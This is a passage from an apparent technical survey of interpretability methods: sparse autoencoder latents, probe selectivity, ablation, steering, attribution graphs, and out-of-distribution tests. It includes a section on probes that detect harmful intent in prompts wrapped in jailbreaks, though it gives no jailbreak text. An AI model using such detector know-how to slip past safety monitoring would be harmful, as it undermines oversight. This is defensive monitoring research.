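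Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in a single setting, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the versions with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. With standard one-latent probing, a different version scored best with each seed. He tested only one language model in this part of the audit. Even a perfectly reliable benchmark would measure the dictionary as a whole, so it couldn't confirm the label of any one latent.

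### Minimum controls for a labelled latent

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new type of autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models. These controls test a method, so a claim about a single latent, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also needs controls for its label.

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
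|---|---|
| Test the label on texts that nobody used to write it. | The label fits only the examples behind it. |
| Sample the latent's activations at every strength and count how many fit the label. | The latent often responds to other things, especially when it is weakly active. |
| Collect varied texts about the bridge without consulting the latent, and count how many activate it. | The label is too broad, or the latent has gaps. |
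| Include near misses, such as other suspension bridges and unrelated uses of "golden" and "gate". | The latent detects something more general, or only certain words. |
| Report F1 or correlation, adjusted to how often the concept really occurs. | High accuracy comes mostly from texts that have nothing to do with the bridge. |
| Find the best-matching latent in a dictionary with a frozen encoder and in one with a frozen decoder, and give it the same tests. | A large dictionary can produce an equally good match without learning all its parts. |
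| Do the same for a copy of the model with random weights, once with random embeddings and once with the trained ones. | The match comes from the text or the embeddings, and later layers need not have learned anything. |
| Compare the latent with a simple list of words. | The latent does no better than a keyword search. |

Even if 100 texts about the bridge all activate the latent, its true miss rate could be about 3%, and with only 20 texts it could be nearly 14%. Researchers should use one set of texts to choose the original latent and its best match from a random dictionary or random model, and a different set to score them. Otherwise, searching through more latents will make the larger dictionary look better.

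## Checking that the model uses the feature

A latent can have no effect on what the model writes, even if its label is accurate and training produced the pattern behind it. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the output.

### Information that plays no part in the output

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) questioned what a probe's accuracy proves. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "bridge" might always be number 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags were random, a probe could get them right only by memorising which word had which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its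 accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could have learned nearly any labelling. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly affected its accuracy on parts of speech.

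*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other experiments had suggested was selective still scored 74.5% on random tags, which led the paper to question the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random task. A word's random tag depends only on which word it is, and activations do contain information about the word's identity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a stricter control, which shuffles the labels between whole sequences so that no word has a fixed label. On a task about odd and even counts, the control probes did no better than guessing, while the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate.

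Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses such information by removing it (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then used the altered activations to generate BERT's word predictions. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

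| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
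| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. Probes could accurately detect where phrases started and ended, but deleting that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much BERT depended on the property.

The random control matters most in the first row, where 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations were deleted. Deleting that many at random was nearly as harmful as targeted deletion, so the drop from 94% to 7% is poor evidence that BERT relied on grammatical relations in particular. For broad parts of speech, the 28-point gap between targeted and random deletion is much more convincing.

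The finding about phrases also has limits. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the directions that encode where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it predicts a word from context. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test would miss.

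### Ablation

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can ablate a single latent by setting its activation to zero and running the later layers as usual. If the model then does worse on inputs where the latent is normally active, that is evidence that the latent is necessary for the model's usual performance on those inputs.

If researchers replace an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction minus one latent, the reconstruction error can itself harm the model's performance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) add the original error back when they measure accuracy, so that only the chosen latents are missing. For comparison, they also repeat each ablation with 20 sets of other latents that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

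In one of their tasks, the prompt gives each of several word pairs a label, such as "find" for the pair "produce" and "smell". Gemma 2 2B then has to give the right label for a jumble of words that contains one of the pairs. Nine latents in a TopK dictionary were active on at least 90% of these prompts. On examples the model had originally got right, removing all nine cut accuracy to 18.4%, while removing the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. The effect isn't always so large. In a ReLU dictionary, removing the five latents chosen for a copying task left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the matched sets.

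This experiment shows that the model needed at least one of the nine latents, though perhaps not all of them. It doesn't show that the group is specific to the task. The reported overlap implies that four of the five TopK latents chosen for copying were also among the nine. To support a claim about one concept, researchers would also have to check that the ablation doesn't impair unrelated abilities.

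If ablating a latent changes nothing, the model may still use the feature. Suppose a later layer responds whenever two latents add up to more than 0.5, and each has an activation of 1. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both does. Absorption can mislead in a similar way, since removing the latent for words starting with L does nothing on "lion", where it is already inactive. Deleting the model's own direction f for that letter would remove the information:

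x′ = x − (x · f)f

Ablating one direction may still not remove the concept, since Elazar and colleagues had to delete 22 directions just to hide the ends of phrases. *Refit the Probe* makes this objection in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A sensible precaution is to train a new probe after the ablation. If the new probe can still detect the concept, the model may be able to as well.

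### Steering

To steer a model, researchers add a latent's direction d to the activation with some strength α:

x′ = x + αd

If steering moves the output towards the concept, the direction is sufficient to produce that change under those conditions, though the model might never produce it in ordinary use. Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests a causal role, but calls steering somewhat artificial because it usually takes a higher activation than the latent would normally reach. The same objection can be made to the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

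Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, so researchers should compare the effect of adding a latent's direction with the effect of adding random directions of the same length. They should also test strengths within the latent's normal range and check whether the model can still do what the user asked. An effect that appears only when the text becomes incoherent is weak evidence of what the latent normally does.

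### Swapping a feature between inputs

Swapping avoids arbitrary strengths by taking the new values from another input. In a test called RAVEL, the model completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of". Researchers run the same sentence with "Tokyo", copy selected latents from that run into the Paris run, and see whether the model answers "Japan" instead of "France". They also check that the model's answers to other questions about Paris, such as which continent it is on, stay the same.

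A successful swap shows that the copied latents were sufficient to bring in the new country, and that whatever the researchers left untouched was not enough to preserve the old one. The second finding comes close to showing that the original values of the swapped latents were necessary, though only for the sentences tested. The swap can still create an unnatural combination of values, because no ordinary sentence produces an activation that partly represents Paris and partly Tokyo.

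The number of latents in the swap also matters. Hoang and colleagues used a method that searches for the smallest set of latents able to swap a city's country. It selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 latents in a ReLU dictionary, nearly a fifth, and 2,828 in a TopK dictionary of the same size. Successfully swapping a fifth of the dictionary is weak evidence about any one latent labelled "France". The test also needs a comparison with partly random dictionaries, because Korznikov and colleagues found that their best such baseline edited facts about cities as well as a fully trained dictionary did.

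### How well latents compare with simple methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of existing latents. They used GPT-4o mini to help create 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included difficult cases in which a related word appeared with a different meaning.

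To test steering, the model was given ordinary instructions to answer while each method pushed it towards the concept. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that repeats "bridge" endlessly therefore scores zero even though it mentions bridges. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and used separate instructions to choose the best one.

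| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model (detection), or adding an instruction to the prompt (steering) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
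| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Latents did poorly at both tasks. Even counting words detected concepts much better than using the latents with matching labels. Using the training examples to choose a latent nearly closed the gap in detection, which suggests that the existing labels were a large part of the problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that those labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns.

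But choosing better detectors did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors, yet it was worse than the latents at steering. A direction can detect a concept well in activations without being good at producing it in text. Anyone who argues that a model uses a feature because a direction detects it accurately has to account for this result.

The model may still use these latents despite their low steering scores. AxBench measures how well a method controls the output, and a latent could contribute to an answer even if changing it is a poor way to control that output. A prompt also affects the model's whole computation, while each steering method in the table alters activations along a single direction.

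### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that many of the latents Wu and colleagues used were unsuitable for steering. To show this, they multiply a latent's direction by the weights that turn the model's final activation into token scores, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score measures how much more likely the model is to continue "In my experience," with a token from the list when the latent is amplified.

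One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responded to the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was nearly zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about a girl in a crowd with her "hair a mess". Most of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled scored high on at most one measure. Input scores were typically high in the first half of the model, and output scores were typically high in the last third. Both were low in between.

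Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average rose to 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, roughly three times what Wu and colleagues had reported for latents in those layers. However, even without selection, latents in the new test averaged 0.293 and 0.387, higher than Wu and colleagues' scores, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was inconsistent. Selection therefore improved the scores by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Arad and colleagues also compared the selected latents with other methods' averages over all concepts, including those whose latents did not pass the selection. Prompting still scored above 1.07 in both layers.

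Their main point holds despite these problems, because choosing latents by effect improved steering in their own test. But the output score comes from amplifying a latent by ten times the strongest activation in the prompt, so it doesn't measure what the latent does at normal strength.

Later work also finds that steering depends on which latents are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that latents chosen and labelled with a supervised method perform close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on AxBench. However, this loses sparse autoencoders' advantage of not needing labelled examples. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), replacing the lower half of several top-ranked groups of latents with latents slightly further down the ranking made some of the groups steer better, so a latent's statistical rank is an unreliable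 guide to its effect.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Steering and ablation test a feature's effect on the final answer, while attribution graphs try to show the intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Grindrod's summary, features for capitals and states become active, followed by one for Texas, which makes "Austin" a more likely answer.

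Lindsey and colleagues built the graph with a cross-layer transcoder. They ran the prompt through the model and added an error term wherever the latents failed to reproduce an MLP block's output exactly. They also kept the attention patterns and the scaling of activations fixed at their values for this prompt. With those fixed, the input to each latent is a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, error terms and the words of the prompt. The contribution of latent s to latent t is

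contribution = zₛ × (dₛ · rₜ)

where zₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is the direction it writes after passing through the fixed parts of the model, and rₜ is the direction that t reads. Suppose a latent that promotes "Austin" receives a total input of 1.0. The Texas latents might contribute 0.5, latents for naming a capital 0.2, the Dallas latents 0.1 directly, and the error terms the remaining 0.2. The researchers remove weak connections and group latents with similar meanings by hand, which makes the graph readable but also depends on their judgement.

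The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the transcoder might reach the same answer differently. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for Texas, the intermediate step, and inserted latents for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". With latents for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". Replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activations to change the answer.

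Swapping the Texas latents for California ones gives better evidence that the model uses the feature than making it talk about Texas does. If the Texas latents only promoted words associated with Texas, we would have no reason to expect the swap to produce California's capital in particular. The result suggests that a later step looks up the capital of whichever state is represented. It doesn't show that the model always works this way, and the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

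Cross-layer transcoders tend to skip intermediate steps, so they are more likely to omit a real step, such as Texas, than to add a false one. The error terms are a bigger problem. They stand for whatever the transcoder missed, and they have no incoming connections in the graph, so nobody can trace what produced them. The method also fixes the attention patterns, so the graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

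### Grammatical features shared across languages

Grammar offers a different kind of test, because a latent can't detect a concept such as "plural" or "past tense" by responding to one particular word. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the open models Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They found latents for number, gender and tense that were active in many languages.

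When Brinkmann and colleagues removed only the latents shared between languages, the accuracy of classifiers that had identified grammatical concepts fell to nearly chance across languages. This shows where the information was, but not that the model used it. So they also altered the latents while the model was translating, and could make targeted changes to the translation's grammar.

The translation experiment is stronger evidence that the model uses the feature. If one set of latents controls the same grammatical property in several languages, separate word lists for each language would not explain this well. But the property is narrow, and a model can pluralize nouns correctly without being able to count the things they refer to.

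### When a latent's trigger and effect differ

A label based on the texts that activate a latent describes its trigger, which may have little to do with its effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare the two directly from the weights, without running any text through the model. For each token t, they use the latent's reading direction r and writing direction d to calculate

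trigger score = r · eₜ  
effect score = d · uₜ

where eₜ is the vector with which the model first represents the token, and uₜ is the vector it uses to score the token as a possible next word. High scores show which tokens would activate the latent and which it would promote.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in early layers had clear trigger tokens, but almost none had clear effect tokens. In the last layer, over half had clear effect tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for e and u, so the two measures gave similar results. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of Gemma 2's latents promoted a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose. They call such latents "semantic", but one of their examples promotes "Ex", "EXC" and "exh", which are related by spelling rather than meaning.

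They checked the effect scores by ablation, removing each latent on the prompt that activated it most strongly and measuring the change in its top token's score. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this change was larger than for a comparable latent without a coherent group of tokens. Other latents mainly changed which earlier tokens the next layer attended to. Such a latent can matter a great deal without promoting any recognisable word, so a test like Arad and colleagues' output score would probably miss it.

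The effect can also change with the context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent from many prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. Let Δᵢ be the list of changes on prompt i. They measured consistency as

C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of different prompts

C is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the scores in the same direction, and close to 0 if the shifts are unrelated. For example, if a latent helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, removing it might make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another. C would then be low even if the latent did the same job in both.

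Hoang and colleagues selected 239 latents for tasks such as copying and applying a rule given in the prompt, and only three had effects in a consistent direction. Among the latents selected for the countries of cities, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had one consistent direction, although a latent for "France" might be expected to have a stable effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of dictionary, had effects that varied within a small number of dimensions, or nearly so. For most of the rest, they could not identify a clear pattern. These results all come from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with at most 64 prompts per latent.

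A latent's trigger and effect can therefore differ for several reasons. The latent may pass information to later steps, as the Texas latents do when they lead to "Austin". It may support an operation whose result depends on the prompt. Or it may reflect a common word pair, like the latent in Arad and colleagues' study that seemed to stand for "contact" but made the model write "lenses". Only the last reason counts against the idea that the model is using a concept, and a swap can help to tell them apart. Replacing Texas with California changes the answer to "Sacramento", whereas a latent that only encodes which word follows "contact" involves no general rule like the one linking states to their capitals.

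## Checking that features hold up on new inputs

Most of the tests so far use text similar to the text in which researchers found the latent. A Golden Gate Bridge latent could pass them and still fail to activate on a mention of the bridge in a court record, or on a child's description of a big red bridge in the fog. Inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) if nothing like them was in the data used to fit a detector. Researchers usually judge latents on OOD inputs by comparing the latents with a dense probe, a classifier that can use every entry of the activation.

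### Why a few features might generalise better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe three things a detector can learn from labelled examples. It can learn noise, which is peculiar to those examples and doesn't help even with new ones from the same source. It can learn spurious correlations, which hold throughout the source but not elsewhere. It can also learn the true signal, which holds everywhere. If every training text about the bridge came from a travel guide, a detector could do well just by recognising travel guides, and training it on more travel guides wouldn't correct this.

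A dense probe can add up thousands of weak cues, some of them spurious. A probe limited to a few latents can't use most of those cues, and if one latent represents the concept itself, training should select that latent. Smith and colleagues therefore expected probes that use a few latents to do better than dense probes on out-of-distribution inputs.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem that supports part of this reasoning. In one of their examples, a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The intended rule fits these photographs perfectly, but so does a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The intended rule depends on fewer features.

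Suppose each input has n features and the correct rule depends on at most k of them. A learner picks any rule that also depends on at most k features and gets all m training examples right. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, the theorem asks for

m ≥ (d + k log n) / ε

where ε is the error rate we are willing to accept. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the rules are: it is the largest number of examples that rules on k given features can label in every possible way. The term k log n is the cost of not knowing in advance which features matter.

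With that many examples, the learned rule will very probably have an error rate of at most ε, even on inputs from a different source. This requires the features in the learned and correct rules to occur with the same frequencies, and in the same combinations, as in training. All other features can change completely.

This overlap condition has to include the learned rule's features. In the pixel example, cats and dogs may be equally common in both sets of photographs, but the rule that depends on the pixel will be wrong about every photograph with a yellow pixel. Sparsity means that at most 2k features have to match, but it doesn't exclude that rule if k is 2 or more.

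Another version of the theorem allows partial overlap. Suppose every pattern of relevant features that appears in at least a fraction ε of the new inputs was at least a tenth as common in training. Then roughly ten times as many training examples are enough. If a common pattern in the new inputs never occurred in training, the theorem guarantees nothing.

Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparse rules on census data. They trained a classifier to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000, then applied it to people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns the classifier used.

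| Columns used | Accuracy on training data, California | Accuracy on new people, California | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.6% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.6% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.9% | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 88.1% | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 barely changed accuracy in California but lowered it by more than nine points in Texas. Someone who tested only on Californians would have seen no reason to prefer the sparser classifier. Eight columns were too few for either state. Aaronson and colleagues describe this as an association between sparsity and out-of-distribution accuracy because they did not check whether the overlap condition held.

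The theorem is not about sparse autoencoders, and applying it to them requires two further assumptions. The concept must depend on only a few of the dictionary's latents, which may be false if the dictionary has blended or split the relevant features. The latents must also mean the same thing on the new inputs.

The theorem also doesn't clearly favour latents over dense probes. Aaronson and colleagues extend it to rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few features, which includes linear probes because they depend on just one direction. Latents can, however, reduce the number of training examples needed. For a linear rule on 20 latents out of 131,072, d + k log n is about 257, whereas the VC dimension of a dense linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions is 3,585. With the constants from the proof, the first figure rises to about 2,440, so the guaranteed reduction is much smaller.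 Once there are enough examples for both methods, performance on new inputs depends on which patterns each has learned.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested their expectation on Gemma 2 9B by trying to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for help with something harmful. A harmful request still counted as harmful if it came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training, but harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting its words, did not. The 4,046 training examples included several jailbreaks and harmless tasks of this sort. The 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples came from other collections of prompts and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

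A dense probe had an AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) of 1.0 on the training examples and on fresh examples from the same sources, and 0.999 on out-of-distribution examples. Single latents couldn't fit even the training examples. Five latents together closed most of the gap with the dense probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set and do nearly perfectly on fresh examples from the same sources. But on the out-of-distribution examples they were clearly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

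The dictionaries might have been at a disadvantage because Google had trained them on ordinary text and not on the model's conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked no better.

They also trained a dense probe on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. On new examples from the training sources, it scored about 0.002 lower than the probe trained on the original activations. On out-of-distribution examples, it scored 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. The reconstructions had lost some information relevant to harmful intent, and testing only on familiar inputs would hardly have revealed the loss.

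The comparison was slightly unfair to the latents. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. Smith and colleagues removed this difference and others like it before comparing the methods, so the dense probe benefited from the removal of a problem that a latent had exposed. They think they could have found such problems without latents, given more time.

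They offer several explanations for the result and suspect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to detect it. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them badly. Its latents for spurious patterns may also be just as good as its latents for the true signal. This last possibility exposes a gap in the original argument, because a dictionary with a latent for question marks makes it easy to build a detector that relies on question marks.

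After these and similar results from other groups, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. It planned to work instead on comparing models, on models built to exhibit deception, and on models that reason before answering. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone wouldn't have been enough to change direction, and also cited the poor steering scores in AxBench and a failed attempt to use latents to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They still considered the method useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour, but speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

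### From 113 datasets to one abstract concept

Harmful intent might simply be an unsuitable concept for this method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. For example, a probe had to predict from a headline whether the article was on the front page, or judge whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

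The study tested whether a researcher who already had five ordinary methods would gain anything by adding probes on latents. For each dataset, it selected the method that did best on validation data, then scored that method on separate test data. With plentiful, balanced data, a probe on latents did best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

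Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions where they expected latents to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, latents gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions.

The out-of-distribution test used eight datasets. Three had translated test sentences, and another three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The other two were existing tests of grammar and logical entailment with deliberately extreme examples. A dense probe generally did better than a probe on latents here too.

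Irrelevant latents caused some of the failures. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the OOD test used sentences in another language. Among the eight latents that best separated the training examples, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to objects used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Using only the top-ranked latent raised the OOD AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. The argument for sparsity implies gains like these, but the language model was given a description of how the test inputs would differ, which a researcher often wouldn't know.

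Some apparent advantages of latents disappeared when the researchers improved the baselines. Latents won on 2.2% of datasets when the researchers used each latent's activation on the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest activation anywhere in the text. That share fell to 8.7% when the dense probe used for comparison could also draw on the whole text.

One commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's lead authors, argues that even an ideal dictionary might do worse than a dense probe in this kind of comparison. The researchers used the same layer for every dataset, and the model may not have a feature for the concept at that layer. A dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, which a probe on a few latents can't do. This is a reasonable objection to using the results to judge how well the dictionary describes the model.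 It also means a dense probe's success doesn't show that the model has a single feature for the concept.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied an abstract concept that takes quite different forms: whether the model can answer a question from what it has been told or already knows. They used questions about short passages, some of which didn't contain the answer, to choose latents and train dense probes. They then tested both on other kinds of question. In one set, the model had to complete a calculation such as n × t, with or without being given the value of t. In another, it was asked the age of either a celebrity or an unknown person.

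On the original kind of question, the best single latents in Gemma 2 were right about 80% of the time and the dense probes about 90%. Neither method was reliable on the new kinds. Several latents and the dense probe did well on the equations at a late layer, but much worse at an earlier one. Some latents did reasonably well on the celebrity questions, but the dense probe did badly. Adding more latents to a probe improved its results on the original questions, but it did no better than the best single latent on the new ones.

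The earlier layer did have latents that worked well on the equations, the celebrities and a set of yes-or-no questions, but they weren't the ones selected using the original questions. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can miss latents that would generalise. It may also be that each latent detects something narrower, such as an undefined variable or an unfamiliar name, and that no single feature represents "answerable". A search through 131,000 latents can also turn up good ones by chance, so a latent chosen on two kinds of question would be better evidence of a shared concept if it also worked on a third.

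### A mixed result for image models

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that sparse autoencoder latents improve out-of-distribution generalisation. They trained sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then tested the classifiers on other images of the same kinds of object. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on the original activations and on the latents.

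| Test images | DINOv2: activations → latents | CLIP: activations → latents | ResNet: activations → latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
| Sketches | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 28.8% → 25.4% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

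For DINOv2, latents raised accuracy on three of the four sets, with a 3.6-point gain on the difficult photographs, but lowered it by almost nine points on the art. Averaged over the four sets, latents lowered accuracy for all three models. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the classifiers trained on the original activations.

The experiment tests whether rewriting activations as latents makes them easier to classify. Its classifiers could use all the latents, so it can't show whether a few true features generalise better than many. The gains for DINOv2 seem to depend on sparsity, because dictionaries trained without the sparsity penalty gave about the same results as the original activations.

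### New combinations of known concepts

An input can also be new because it combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. A model's training data may include the Golden Gate Bridge and penguins thousands of times each, but never together. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that superposition makes such inputs hard for both linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

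In the smallest example, two-dimensional activations store three concepts, at most two of which are present at a time. The training data combine concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data combine concept 1 with concept 3. One task is to determine whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5.

To see what goes wrong, suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. Only one linear rule gets every training case right, and it tests whether

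z₁ − z₃ > 0.5

where z₁ and z₃ are the strengths of concepts 1 and 3. Those two concepts never occur together in training, so subtracting z₃ does no harm there. On the new combination, it makes concept 1 look too weak. If both strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, the rule misses three-quarters of the cases in which concept 1 is above 0.5.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder can fail in the same way. Suppose the encoder computes z₁ − z₃ for concept 1's latent and z₃ − z₁ for concept 3's, then replaces negative results with zero. Both latents are correct on all the training data, but when both concepts are present at full strength, both latents are inactive.

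Iterative sparse coding instead starts with every strength at zero. It compares the resulting reconstruction with the activation, adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error, and shrinks them slightly to keep most at zero. It repeats these steps for each activation, often more than a hundred times. If it has the right directions and can't use negative strengths, only a combination of concepts 1 and 3 fits the new activation, even if that combination has not occurred before. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' version of the example, sparse coding recovered all three pairs, while the autoencoder failed to reconstruct the one missing from its training data.

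The next simulations were larger, with up to 10,000 concepts. When iterative coding used the true directions, it identified concept 1 in withheld combinations with about 97% accuracy at every size. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the concept, and the failures came from the methods used to read them.

To find which part of the autoencoders was failing, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each dictionary and replaced the encoder with iterative coding. They measured recovery as the average correlation between true strengths and the matching latents. The replacement made little difference, with recovery mostly staying between 0.15 and 0.4. A dictionary learned with iterative coding from the start reached 0.75 to 0.95. In parts of the paper, they attribute the failure to the encoder, but this experiment suggests that the main problem was the dictionary, whose directions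 were wrong.

TopK was an exception when there were only 100 concepts, because its encoder was a large part of the problem. Its dictionary's directions were nearly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and iterative coding with that dictionary reached a recovery of about 0.87. But about half the latents that TopK's own encoder activated were wrong. With 5,000 concepts, neither the autoencoders nor the iterative method learned the right directions, and only about 3% of the latents that TopK activated were correct.

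Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate how many dimensions a layer needs if it stores a million concepts, with 100 present at a time. Iterative methods would need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000, while a typical layer has about 4,000. Both estimates set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they show how differently the two requirements grow but don't establish that linear probes fail in real models.

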